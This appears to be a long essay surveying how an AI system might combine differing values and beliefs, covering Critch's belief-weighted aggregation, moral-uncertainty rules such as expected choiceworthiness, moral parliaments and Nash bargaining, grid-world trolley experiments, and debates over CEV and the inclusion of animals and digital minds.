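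In the comments on the post about Harsanyi's theorem, a reader raises a version of this problem that slight changes would not solve. One agent cares only about whether 90% of the universe becomes paperclips, and the other only about whether 90% becomes staples. Each has a 30% chance of getting its way in a fight. Both would do better with a coin toss, which gives each a 50% chance, but either would do worse than fighting if the other were certain to win. No machine that maximises expected utility can prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. One solution proposed in the discussion is for the agents to toss the coin first and then build a machine that serves the winner. The reader accepts that this works technically but finds it unsatisfying, because the agents have to work out a fair lottery for themselves and the machine's preferences don't reflect what they jointly want.

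### When the parties disagree about the facts

So far, the parties have wanted different things but agreed about the probabilities. Critch's main result is about parties who disagree about those too.

In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They could have the robot cut the cake in half, which is worth 20 to each. Or they could have it give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each is 90% sure of getting the whole cake under this policy and so values it at 27, which means both prefer it to an even split.

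A robot that looked at the cake and then maximised a sum with fixed weights could not carry out this policy. Whatever the cake's colour, it would give Alice the whole cake if her weight were above two-thirds, give Bob the whole cake if her weight were below one-third, and cut the cake in half if her weight were in between. Critch also rules out using the colour to break ties at exactly one-third or two-thirds. At least one of Alice and Bob would expect to do worse with any such robot than with the bet.

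To be Pareto optimal, the machine must use each party's own beliefs to estimate how well a policy serves that party. It must also change the weights as it makes observations, multiplying each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the machine observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gave a probability of 0.9 to what the machine sees while Bob gave it 0.3. Their weights become 0.45 and 0.15, or 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling to add up to 1. If the same thing happens again, they become 0.9 and 0.1.

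Small differences in accuracy also add up. If Alice gives a probability of 0.6 to each of twenty observations and Bob gives each 0.5, her weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.97.

The arithmetic is the same as in Bayesian updating, where a person shifts belief towards whichever theory predicted the evidence better. Critch shows that the machine behaves as if somebody had tossed a weighted coin at the start to choose between two worlds. In one, Alice is right about the facts and her utility function is the correct one to maximise. In the other, Bob is right about both. The machine then gathers evidence about which world it is in. Critch calls the coin a fiction, but it lets him treat the machine as an ordinary maximiser of a single objective. He adds that a person who made decisions this way might feel as though they were discovering the answer to a moral question by observing the world.

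If the parties have the same beliefs, every observation multiplies their weights by the same number, so their relative weights stay fixed. Critch's result then reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

### Would the losing side accept it?

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple machine of this kind and examined how the losing party would see its behaviour. The machine moves around a grid that represents a frozen lake. One party wants it to reach Goal 1 and believes every move will succeed. The other wants it to reach Goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so that 20% of moves take the machine to a different neighbouring square from the one intended.

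In the first run, the ice was not slippery, and the machine began by heading for Goal 2. Each successful move increased the relative weight of the party that expected no slips, and eight in a row multiplied its weight relative to the other party's by about six. By the ninth frame, the machine had turned towards Goal 1. In the other run, the ice was slippery and the machine slipped on its first move. The party that had ruled out slips lost all its weight, and the machine went to Goal 2.

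The researchers then estimated what the losing party would expect at each stage by running 100 simulations from each position under that party's own beliefs. In the first run, the party that wanted Goal 2 expected a good result until the machine turned, when its expectations fell sharply. In the slippery run, the losing party's expectations collapsed after the first move. Desai and colleagues note that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. They did not test whether it would, because the parties were sets of beliefs and goals in a program and had no way to leave.

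Critch argues that the parties have to accept the shifting weights or miss out on a deal they both prefer when they bargain. This is true of Alice and Bob before the robot sees the cake, but their agreement depends on beliefs that cannot both be correct. Between them they expect 54 points. The robot will give the whole cake to one person, which produces only 30 points, whereas cutting it in half would produce 40. If red and green were equally likely, each person would average 15 points from the bet, compared with a certain 20 from sharing. A mediator who wanted both to do well might reasonably advise them not to bet.

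The parties might also stop disagreeing after talking. Tomasik hopes that very rational future agents will have few lasting disagreements about facts, because each will treat the other's opinion as evidence. Critch assumes that his parties already know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He concedes that this is unrealistic when one party knows that the other has seen something it hasn't, and suggests that a party might give up some of its weight in exchange for that information.

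A further problem is that Critch's theorem, as he acknowledges, doesn't account for the disagreement point, which is what the parties could get on their own. Two nations might sign the agreement because each expected to win the bet, but after a run of bad predictions, one could find that it would do better with a separate machine. If it could still leave, the agreement might collapse just when it was supposed to settle the bet, but if it couldn't, signing would have been risky. The nations could guarantee each other a minimum weight, but each would then expect less from the deal when it signed.

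A party could also protect itself by misreporting its beliefs, which Critch lists as an unsolved problem. On the frozen lake, the party that was certain the machine would not slip could have claimed there was a 1% chance of slipping. After the first slip, its weight relative to the other party's would then have fallen to a twentieth of what it was, instead of to zero.

The rule is fairly harmless in a bet over a cake, but it could have worse effects in a machine that the welfarists and ecologists owned together. If the welfarists predicted the weather or the economy poorly, the machine would give less weight to the suffering of wild animals, even though a bad forecast is no evidence that suffering matters less.

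## Bargaining between moral views inside one system

Unlike the welfarists and the ecologists, who each know what they want, a designer working alone may find several moral views plausible and have to build the machine before she can tell which is right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. She can describe it with credences, degrees of belief that add up to 1. For example, she might give a credence of 0.9 to the view that only happiness matters and 0.1 to the view that only suffering matters.

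A designer doesn't need the agreement of moral views, because they can't leave a negotiation or build a rival machine. She still needs a rule for combining them, and can again choose between adding their scores and bargaining.

### Expected choiceworthiness

The most popular rule for handling moral uncertainty, maximising expected choiceworthiness, treats it like uncertainty about empirical facts. Each view gives every option a score, called its choiceworthiness. The designer multiplies each score by her credence in that view, adds the results, and picks the option with the highest total. Newberry and Ord (2021) treat this rule as the main rival to their own proposal in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

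A simpler rule is to follow whichever view has the highest credence, but it can give very bad results. Newberry and Ord imagine someone who is 90% sure of utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions of it, and 10% sure of egoism. Each version of utilitarianism has a credence of only 9%, so under this rule she would have to act as an egoist. The rule also ignores how much is at stake. A system following it would commit an act that is an atrocity according to a view with 49% credence if a view with 51% credence slightly favoured that act.

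Expected choiceworthiness avoids both problems, but it can let a view with very low credence decide the outcome. Suppose the designer has a credence of 0.01 in a view on which option A is better than option B by 1,000, and a credence of 0.99 in a view on which B is better than A by 1. The first view contributes 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 in favour of A, and the second contributes only 0.99 in favour of B, so the machine chooses A even though the designer is 99% sure that the first view is wrong.

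Philosophers call this fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give the example of Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer. She still devotes nearly all her time and money to helping them, because about 10<sup>19</sup> are alive at any time. Many people think she is making a mistake, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are less sure, since tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes can also determine which choice is best under ordinary expected utility theory.

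### Putting moral views on one scale

Whether a view takes over depends on the units of its scores. Suppose the designer has a credence of 0.9 in the happiness view and 0.1 in the suffering view, and has to choose between the painful algorithm, which yields 110 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, and the painless one, which yields 100 units of happiness. Let s be the number of points on the happiness view's scale that equal one point on the suffering view's scale. Compared with the painless algorithm, the painful one gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 points from the happiness view and loses 0.1 × 100 × s = 10s points from the suffering view.

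If s is 1, the machine runs everything painlessly, even though the suffering view has only a tenth of the credence. If s is 0.5, it runs everything painfully, as it would if the designer had never considered the suffering view. If s is 1,000, a credence of about one in 10,000 in the suffering view is enough to rule out the painful algorithm.

Neither view determines what s should be, and the comparison may not make sense for some pairs of views. For example, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) contrast a strict duty-based ethics that only permits or forbids acts with a form of utilitarianism that only ranks outcomes as better or worse.

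One solution is to rescale the views so that their scores are equally spread out. The designer could score each view's best option as 1 and its worst as 0. Or she could use variance normalisation, which gives every view's scores the same variance (average squared distance from the mean). Newberry and Ord report that a 2020 study by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues found variance normalisation the most promising method.

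If the two algorithms are the only options, either method makes the gap between them equally large for both views, so the machine follows the happiness view, which has the higher credence, and picks the painful algorithm. If the machine can also leave the computers off, the result changes. Neither view ranks this option above the painless algorithm, but it extends the happiness view's range from 10 units to 110, so the 10 units between the algorithms count for less. On the scale from 0 to 1, the painful algorithm now scores 0.90 and the painless one about 0.92, so the machine switches to the painless one. Variance normalisation leads to the same switch.

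Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only among Pareto optimal options. That removes the effect of leaving the computers off, an option that nobody would choose but that was the only reason the suffering view had prevailed. The machine then goes back to the painful algorithm.

### A parliament of moral views

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a morally uncertain person could imagine a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person acts on the result. Newberry and Ord, who develop the idea, favour a voting method in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a view with few delegates then has some chance of winning, so the other delegates have a reason to offer it concessions.

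A lottery could occasionally select an option that nearly every delegate opposes. To prevent this, Newberry and Ord propose that the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, but that the option with the most votes then wins. Real politicians would soon realise that no lottery takes place, but because these delegates are imaginary, we can assume they don't know. A language model could also simulate the bargaining, much as *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* does with stakeholders.

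Newberry and Ord's main example is Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Her parliament has 40 delegates who count only human welfare and want the pie. Another 30 also count the welfare of vertebrates, but not clams, and want the linguine. Ten count the welfare of all animals and want the curry, while 20 object only to pork. Following the most credible view would mean eating the pie, and choosing the dish most likely to be permissible would mean eating the linguine. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that the example lacks the detail needed to derive it.

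Majority votes in a parliament can also produce circular preferences. Suppose three equal groups of delegates rank three options in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A machine that put these options to its parliament one pair at a time could keep switching between them without settling on one.

### Credence as bargaining power

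Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave out the voting and use a version of Nash's rule in which credences act as bargaining power. With two views, the machine picks the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)<sup>p₁</sup> × (u₂ − d₂)<sup>p₂</sup>

where u₁ and u₂ are the option's scores on the two views, d₁ and d₂ are the scores at the disagreement point, and p₁ and p₂ are the credences. Dividing a view into two identical copies makes no difference, because the exponents of the copies add up to the original. As in Nash's original rule, units don't matter, so a view can't take over merely because its numbers are large.

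In one example, each view scores its favourite option at 1 and the other view's favourite at 0, and both score a third option at 0.7. If the disagreement point is 0 for each view, the bargaining rule picks the third option whenever both credences are between 0.3 and 0.7. One would hope for this result from a bargain, but maximising expected choiceworthiness with the same scores also produces it, because the third option's expected score is always 0.7 and that of each view's favourite is only the credence in that view.

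The rules can lead to different choices when returns are constant. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who is unsure whether a pound does more good if he spends it on poverty or on animal welfare. If neither cause has diminishing returns, he maximises expected choiceworthiness by giving everything to one of them, unless they tie exactly. The bargaining rule can lead him to divide the money in proportion to his credences, which is what many people feel they should do.

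If the machine applies the rule to the two algorithms in the same way, it runs 90 units of computing painfully and 10 painlessly. The suffering view now affects the outcome without fully determining it, but the machine still causes 90 units of suffering.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt this is the right kind of compromise. The rule depends only on each view's expected score, so it rates a 90% chance of running everything painfully and a 10% chance of running everything painlessly as highly as a split with the same expected scores. They don't think people who like to divide their donations would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin for the whole sum.

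### What happens if the views disagree

When two nations bargain, the disagreement point is a fact about the world. Moral views bargain only metaphorically, so the designer has to choose the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates, and the table shows how they affect the two algorithms when the credences are 0.9 and 0.1. The machine can also leave its computers off. The lottery assumes that the suffering view would use the painless algorithm if it won.

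| Disagreement point | Computing run painfully |
|---|---|
| Each view's worst score among Pareto optimal options | 90 units |
| Each view's worst score among all options | 0 units |
| A lottery in which each view's chance of deciding equals its credence | 90 units |
| Computers off | 0 units |

If the computers stay off when the two views fail to reach a deal, every option that both views accept is free of suffering. The painless algorithm is then chosen even if the suffering view has a credence of one in a million. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that some disagreement points allow this kind of fanaticism, and that no choice of disagreement point is uniquely compelling.

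Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a different one, based on a market. They imagine an owner for each moral view, who holds a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that view and can spend it freely if there is no deal. Suppose Jane is equally torn between a view on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is wrong. Without a deal, one owner would spend half of Jane's savings on fertility treatment and the other would spend half on contraception, and the effects would cancel out. This outcome scores 0 on both views. Spending everything on mosquito nets would score 3 on both, so the owners would agree to do that.

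The market doesn't fully settle how much suffering the two algorithms cause. The suffering view owns 10 units of computing and is indifferent between running them painlessly and leaving them off, but the amount of suffering depends on which it would do without a deal. If it would run them painlessly, the views have nothing to trade and the other 90 units run painfully. If it would leave them off, both views can gain from a deal. Under the version of Nash's rule that Kaczmarek and colleagues use, which gives the two bargainers equal power, the painful share then falls from 90 units to 40.

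### Bargaining over decisions together or one by one

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate their other main worry with Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She finds utilitarianism and common-sense morality equally plausible. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly opposes killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. In the table, the utilitarian score comes first.

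| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If the views bargain over each decision separately, the rule requires Jenny to toss a coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected score is 0 on both views. If they bargain over both decisions together, each view gives way on the decision that matters less to it. Jenny lets the two die and spends the money on extinction risk, which scores 9 on both views.

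Greaves's slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* raise the same issue with the example of someone who is 90% sure that eating meat is fine and slightly preferable, and 10% sure that it is seriously wrong. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would probably mean refraining. The Nash rule, applied to this choice alone, recommends a 90% chance of eating the meat. The rule can take account of how much the choice matters to each view only when there is something else to bargain over.

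Ideally, a machine would bargain once over every decision it will ever make, but this is impractical. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think that any smaller grouping of decisions is arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the options should be the plans an agent can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily decide about the killing and the money together, but nobody can plan a whole life at once. On this principle, a machine that could plan further ahead would have to bargain over more decisions at once, and might treat the same moral problem differently from a person with the same credences.

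Expected choiceworthiness gives Jenny the same answer either way if the scales stay fixed. But if she rescales the views separately for each decision, both decisions end in a tie. Greaves notes that this kind of rescaling has many of the same difficulties as the Nash rule.

### Which rule is better

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, mainly because of the coin tosses and the grouping of decisions. The final version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (*Journal of Moral Philosophy*, 2024), leaves open whether bargaining is better or worse than expected choiceworthiness with normalised scales.

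Michael Plant is more favourable to bargaining, and in *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) he tentatively concludes that it is the better approach. He considers someone with 60% credence in a view that prioritises preventing human extinction and 40% in one that prioritises helping the poor. Under bargaining, this person would divide their donations between the two causes. Maximising expected choiceworthiness could send all of the money to preventing extinction, even if their credence in the first view were only 1%. Bargaining would also lead someone with 10% credence in Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries should give away much of their wealth to give away roughly a tenth of theirs, instead of nearly everything they could spare.

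Plant also questions the analogy with ordinary uncertainty. He thinks it reasonable to give up saving one life for certain in order to take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. But he thinks it would be a mistake to give up saving that one life in order to convert somebody to a religion that you think has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and that values a conversion as highly as saving a billion lives. Expected choiceworthiness treats the two gambles alike. Yet saving the billion lives would certainly have value if you succeeded, whereas you are sure to achieve the conversion and almost sure that it is worthless.

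Bargaining works less well when a machine could learn more about ethics. The imagined bargainers are each certain of their own view, so none expects to learn anything from further study. Plant points out that they would support or oppose study depending on whether they expected their view to gain or lose credence. Someone who already knows which way her credences will move should arguably move them now. But even if no view is expected to gain or lose credence on average, the bargainers have little reason to devote resources to finding out which view is right. A machine that followed them might never investigate a moral mistake that its designers would have wanted it to discover.

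The rule can also fail when a view is indifferent to everything. Greaves notes that even a small credence in such a view means the rule gives almost no guidance. That view gains nothing from any deal, so the product is zero whatever the machine does. The designer could leave the view out, but a view on which the decision matters very slightly would still have bargaining power equal to its full credence, because the rule ignores the size of its scores.

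### Trolley problems in a grid world

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) tried two ways of combining moral views in trained agents. They built four small grid worlds in which a runaway trolley heads for a group of people. The agent can throw a switch to divert the trolley, but this harms whoever is on the other track. In some versions the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, sometimes only after lying to a guard, and in one it can set off a "doomsday" that harms a great many people.

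The agent divides its credence between two sets of rewards. The utilitarian rewards count all harm equally. The deontological rewards count harm only if the agent causes it, and penalise pushing the man more than throwing the switch.

One of the combining rules, Nash voting, is named after the Nash equilibrium, not the Nash bargaining solution. Each view gets an equal budget of votes to cast for or against actions during an episode. The votes are weighted by credence, and the action with the highest total wins. A voting strategy is learned for each view to raise that view's score. The other rule, variance voting, doesn't allow strategic voting. It estimates how well each action will turn out on each view, rescales the estimates by their typical spread across the situations the agent meets, weights them by credence and adds them up. This extends variance-normalised expected choiceworthiness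 to sequences of decisions.

In the basic trolley problem, the view with more credence won under Nash voting whether the trolley threatened two people or many, because each view used its whole voting budget on the only decision. When the agents faced two trolley problems with one budget, and didn't know how many people the second would threaten, they sometimes saved votes for it. Under variance voting, the number of people affected the outcome even with a single decision.

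Another test included a compromise option. Pushing the man harmed one person, throwing the switch harmed two, and doing nothing harmed a larger group. Pushing scored best under the utilitarian rewards and doing nothing scored best under the deontological rewards, but the switch was not the worst option under either. Variance voting chose the switch when the credences were fairly close. Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never did. It chose the best option under whichever view had slightly more credence, although it sometimes produced compromises if the views were trained without information about which opponent they would face.

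Variance voting did worse when the researchers added the doomsday option. Neither view favoured doomsday, but its presence often changed the agent's choice from throwing the switch to doing nothing. Doomsday's reward was −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, so it stretched the utilitarian scale much more. If the trolley threatens ten people and variance voting sets its scales from that situation alone, the agent needs just over 50% credence in utilitarianism to throw the switch when doomsday is not an option, and about 77% when it is. Nash voting did not have this problem.

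Ecoffet and Lehman link these failures to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. It implies that a voting rule that doesn't use chance can't satisfy two of Nash's conditions, Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives, unless one view always gets its way. Variance voting satisfies the first condition but not the second. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, but don't prove, that Nash voting does the reverse.

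The experiments were an early demonstration that used short episodes and hand-written moral scores, and Nash voting often failed to settle into a stable pattern. They still show that a rule can reflect credences and produce choices that few people would defend.

### Credences that change with the situation

More recent work has looked at how a system should set each view's influence. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) lets the people involved rank moral theories instead of weighting them. Every concern of a higher-ranked theory comes before any concern of a lower-ranked one. An improbable view can no longer dominate by assigning very large values to outcomes, but small differences in rank become decisive. If the happiness view ranked just above the suffering view, the machine would run the painful algorithm for the slightest gain in happiness. When theories have equal rank, the planner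 needs another way to choose.

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue that credences should also depend on what the machine can know. In their example, a firefighting robot in a blockaded hospital can reach only one of two rooms. One contains an unconscious patient, and the other insulin that could save many diabetics if the blockade continues. The robot has little time or computing power to predict when the blockade will end, so Szabo and Modgil would give utilitarianism less credence when the robot evaluates saving the insulin, but not when it evaluates saving the patient.

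If a system's credence in each moral view varies from one action to another, it can reject an option that every view prefers. Suppose utilitarianism scores option A at 10 and option B at 9, while a duty-based view scores them at 2 and 1. Both views prefer A. If the system gives utilitarianism a credence of 0.1 when evaluating A and 0.5 when evaluating B, with the rest going to the duty-based view, the credence-weighted scores are 2.8 for A and 5 for B, so the system chooses B.

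Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. They don't think the result is necessarily a mistake, because the context may give the machine a good reason to trust one evaluation less than another. But in this example the credences do more than express doubt about a prediction. Utilitarianism favours A, and the machine rejects A because it gives less weight to utilitarianism's high score for A. A designer could instead have the machine lower its estimate of how many people the insulin would save and leave its moral credences unchanged.

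## Whose values are represented, and what this means for those who suffer

A designer who imagines a bargain between moral views can include delegates for the view that animal suffering matters, even though animals can't take part themselves. Animals are not represented in this way when the bargain is among people, companies or nations, and neither are people not yet born or the digital minds that future systems might create.

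People who care most about suffering therefore have good reason to distrust bargaining. A maximiser may agree to run the painless algorithm because suffering reducers could otherwise take control from it. The beings who would have suffered have no bargaining power of their own, so their number affects the deal only if somebody with power cares how many would suffer.

Tomasik recommends compromise even though he sees no way to stop it favouring the powerful. However, he thinks a small movement should be careful about when it settles. He expects concern for wild animals to grow, so he would not accept an early deal that offered little. He compares the decision to a founder's choice of whether to sell a company. Waiting can go wrong, as it did for Groupon, which turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that on the stock market by 2012.

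*The case against AI alignment*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, raises the same problem. It argues that a machine that faithfully served human wishes could be worse than one that killed everybody, because almost everyone hates or doesn't care about some group, and the machine could keep the victims alive to suffer. Some commenters objected that extreme cruelty is rare. Others answered that it needs only a few selfish people and a society that doesn't much mind, as when slaveowners abused their slaves.

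One commenter hoped for a bargaining procedure that armies and states could verify and trust enough to stand down. Another asked what would happen to those with no bargaining power, such as animals. The reply was that advanced AI will leave all of humanity without bargaining power, so a procedure that ignores the weak will eventually destroy those who are now strong. This argument gives the strong a reason to protect the weak only if they expect to become weak themselves. People who fix their own values in the AI while they still have influence won't need bargaining power later, because the AI will already serve them.

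### Four ways to decide who counts

Suppose a town with 100 people and 900 farm animals is building a machine to run its farms. On each unit of land, a cruel method produces 1.1 units of food and 1 unit of suffering, while a kind method produces 1 unit of food and no suffering. Ninety-five people care only about food. The other five, who own 1% of the town's wealth, care only about reducing suffering.

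The machine adds up everyone's scores, using weights that sum to 1. It chooses the kind method if those who object to suffering have a combined weight above 1/11, or about 9%.

| Who counts | Weight against suffering | Method |
|---|---|---|
| People, in proportion to their wealth | 1% | Cruel |
| Every living person equally | 5% | Cruel |
| Every living person equally, by the views they would hold after reflection, if 20 more would come to care only about suffering | 25% | Kind |
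| Every person and animal equally | 90.5% | Kind |

Under the first two rules, the animals depend entirely on the five people who speak for them. Counting people equally removes the advantage of wealth, and it is simple enough that rival factions might settle on it rather than argue over something more complicated. But the rich would have to agree to give up their advantage. If a few governments and companies negotiate over a powerful AI, they may well choose weights closer to their actual strength.

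A small group can have more influence than its size alone would give it if the rule accounts for how much people care. With equal weights, the machine would choose the kind method if each of the five minded a unit of suffering more than 1.9 times as much as each of the others valued a unit of food. If wealth set the weights, that threshold would rise to 9.9 times. The five could also trade their say over roads and schools for better treatment of the animals.

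### The extrapolated wishes of humanity

Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), counts people equally but goes beyond what they want now. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, describes a machine that would work out what each living human would want if they knew everything the machine knew, could consider all the arguments, and understood themselves perfectly. Similarly, if a friend asks for orange juice and there is only lemonade in the refrigerator, you might bring the lemonade because you expect your friend would want it if they could see inside.

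The machine would act only where most people's extrapolated wishes agree. For example, it would prevent people from being turned into paperclips if nearly everyone would object, but it would let people choose their own pizza toppings if they would still disagree.

CEV is attractive partly because people can agree on the procedure before anyone knows the result. The article compares them to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program a figure into a machine, and both would dislike an average of the two, but they could agree to build a machine that weighs the evidence. The happiness faction and the downside-focused designers might accept CEV for the same reason, each expecting reflection to favour its own view, though at least one of them may be wrong.

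This proposal does not extrapolate the wishes of animals, so people still have to speak for them. The article argues that a small group could do this successfully, because CEV need not work like a majority vote. A few people with a strong preference could outweigh many with a weak one. Once a superintelligence can provide plenty for everyone, most people would have little to gain from hurting animals, so a determined minority should be able to prevent that harm without seizing control of the superintelligence.

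This is plausible for factory farming, since a superintelligence could presumably make meat without animals. It is less reassuring where other people would have to give up something they value, as deep ecologists would if the superintelligence interfered with predators.

### The utilitarian critique and the replies

In *CEV*, Tomasik argued that people who want to reduce suffering should not rely on the proposal. He thought nobody was likely to carry it out, because an army would build a machine that kept its own country dominant, and a company's machine would reflect the values of the few people in charge. Someone with unusual concerns would therefore do better to spread those concerns than to promote a general scheme that many others already had reason to support.

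Tomasik also expected to dislike the results. The choice of minds seemed arbitrary to him, since it included living humans but not animals, the dead, or people who might have been born. There are also countless ways to extrapolate a mind, and small differences between them could lead to very different conclusions. Some conflicts might survive any amount of reflection. People have thought hard about abortion and still disagree. Some people want to spread life through the universe whatever suffering it brings, and others believe that sinners should burn forever. Tomasik did not want these values included. He thought a future full of paperclips might even contain less suffering than one shaped by humanity's extrapolated wishes.

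Some readers of the essay defended CEV. One argued that people who want others tortured don't want it nearly as much as the victims want to avoid it, so a rule that accounts for strength of feeling would favour the victims. Another observed that people value hamburgers, not the suffering of cattle, and that a superintelligence could supply hamburgers without the suffering. Defenders of wild nature might also change their minds once they understood how much suffering it contains.

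Tomasik replied that some of them had already grasped it. He cited the environmental philosopher Ned Hettinger, who holds that respect for nature includes respect for painful killing, and a friend who wants to spread life widely and accepts that this would create much suffering. Another reader complained that supporters of CEV dismiss any unpleasant value by saying people would drop it if they knew more, without explaining why they would.

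The most practical reply extended Yudkowsky's worry that people would fight over a machine that left out their values. If they raced to build their own first, mistakes made in a hurry could do more harm than modest differences in values. This is a good reason to include people who could join the race, but it doesn't apply to animals, which can't join it.

Tomasik later became more sympathetic. In a note on his views as of 2013–14, he still worried about what CEV would conclude, but said that cooperation means accepting less than everything to avoid getting nothing.

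### Including every sentient being

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, the independent researcher Adrià Moret proposes that the machine extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings, meaning those able to have good or bad experiences. He would include anything with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. For an animal, the machine would model its mind in detail and work out what that mind would want if it knew more and could think better, without changing the animal itself.

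Moret imagines an AI that extrapolates only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive whose company built it. Men might decide on reflection to treat women as equals, but few people would accept the risk that they wouldn't when women could be included from the start. He thinks animals face a greater risk under ordinary CEV, because people care less about beings unlike themselves and already factory-farm animals for their taste.

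He adds that animals and digital minds are easier to harm on a vast scale than biological humans. Digital minds may be easy to copy. Wild animals keep reproducing and suffering without human involvement, whereas humans in misery would try to change their situation. People may also be unsure whether a strange mind is suffering, which makes it easier to keep doing what may be harming it.

A machine designed to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted could create vast numbers of digital minds with trivial wishes and satisfy those. Moret's machine instead serves the beings that exist at the time and includes new ones as they appear. Because the existing beings would know that new ones would be included, they would have reason not to fill the world with minds whose wishes they disliked.

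Protection therefore starts only once the victims exist. Moret accepts that human wishes might still lead the machine to begin something terrible, such as spreading wild animals to other planets. He expects that the new victims' desire to escape suffering would stop the project almost at once. That depends on the victims outweighing everyone who wanted it to continue, and on the machine recognising that they suffer.

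Deciding how much weight to give each being is a serious problem for the proposal. If each insect counts as much as a person, insects outweigh humans by more than a billion to one. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* objected that sentience has no clear lower limit, citing amoebas and ants. Designers could weight each being by how sentient it seems, but they would have to choose the scale, and the result might depend almost entirely on that choice.

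Moret reports Yudkowsky's objection that animals' extrapolated wishes might be so unlike ours that we would hate the outcome. A predator's wishes might favour killing, for example. Moret answers that prey would oppose the killing far more strongly than predators would want it. In the discussion of Tomasik's essay, someone predicted that including chickens would produce "a lot of chicken feed". Tomasik asked how anyone knew this was wrong. His point was that much of the answer depends on whose minds we choose to extrapolate.

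Yudkowsky's other objection, as Moret describes it, is that giving animals a direct say would be unfair, because many people oppose it and the programmers would be siding with those who favour it. Yet Yudkowsky would include young children and people who have never heard of AI, who have no more influence over the programmers than animals do. Moret reasonably concludes that animals' lack of power can't justify leaving them out.

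Moret is less sure that anyone should try to carry out his proposal. A machine that valued digital minds would have more reason than an indifferent one to create enormous numbers of them, and it might then, through some error, fail to notice that they were suffering. If the people in charge strongly preferred ordinary CEV, a campaign for the wider version could also provoke a backlash that left animals worse off.

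### Norms that stakeholders agree on

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that designers should add up preferences at all. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, which a utility function leaves out. Designers also can't use expected utility theory to determine which preferences are acceptable, because even a sadist's preferences can be consistent. They propose that each AI system follow norms suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that all relevant stakeholders negotiate and agree on these norms. No single system would then have to serve the combined preferences of humanity.

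This is a contractualist approach, which bases rules on what people could agree to. In the farming town, people would discuss what a decent farm manager may do to an animal instead of reporting how much they value food. Someone who always buys the cheapest meat might still agree that a manager must not let cows starve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think current methods often confuse these two kinds of judgement.

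Animals might do better under such norms than under a count of preferences. One reader of Tomasik's essay pointed out that the public buys meat from farms where animals lead awful lives, but also supports laws against cruelty.

A cow can't agree to anything, so whether contractualism can cover her depends on why agreement matters. If people follow rules because each gains when the others follow them too, the cow has nothing to offer and no claim on them. If a rule must be one that everyone it affects could reasonably accept, a human trustee could consider it on her behalf. People already do this for infants and for adults who can't follow moral rules, because their well-being matters whether or not they can negotiate.

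A trustee can be confident that a cow would reject being left in pain. It is much harder to know whether she would accept a pleasant life that ended in early slaughter if the alternative were never existing. The trustee would have to judge the value of a short, happy life, and the happiness faction and the downside-focused designers would probably appoint trustees with different views on this. The same difficulty arises when a language model simulates a negotiation that includes absent parties. In both cases, someone must also decide beforehand who is a relevant stakeholder.

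### Giving standing to cruel views

A rule that includes everybody also includes people with cruel or mistaken values. Tomasik imagines Farmer Joe, who believes that African Americans should be slaves and doesn't want anyone to change his mind. Tomasik accepts that persuading Joe would technically harm him, even if it were done entirely with good arguments. But he expects a compromise to be more than 99% against slavery, because Joe's opponents have far more power over the future. They might also offer Joe a couple of shirts in return for letting them persuade him.

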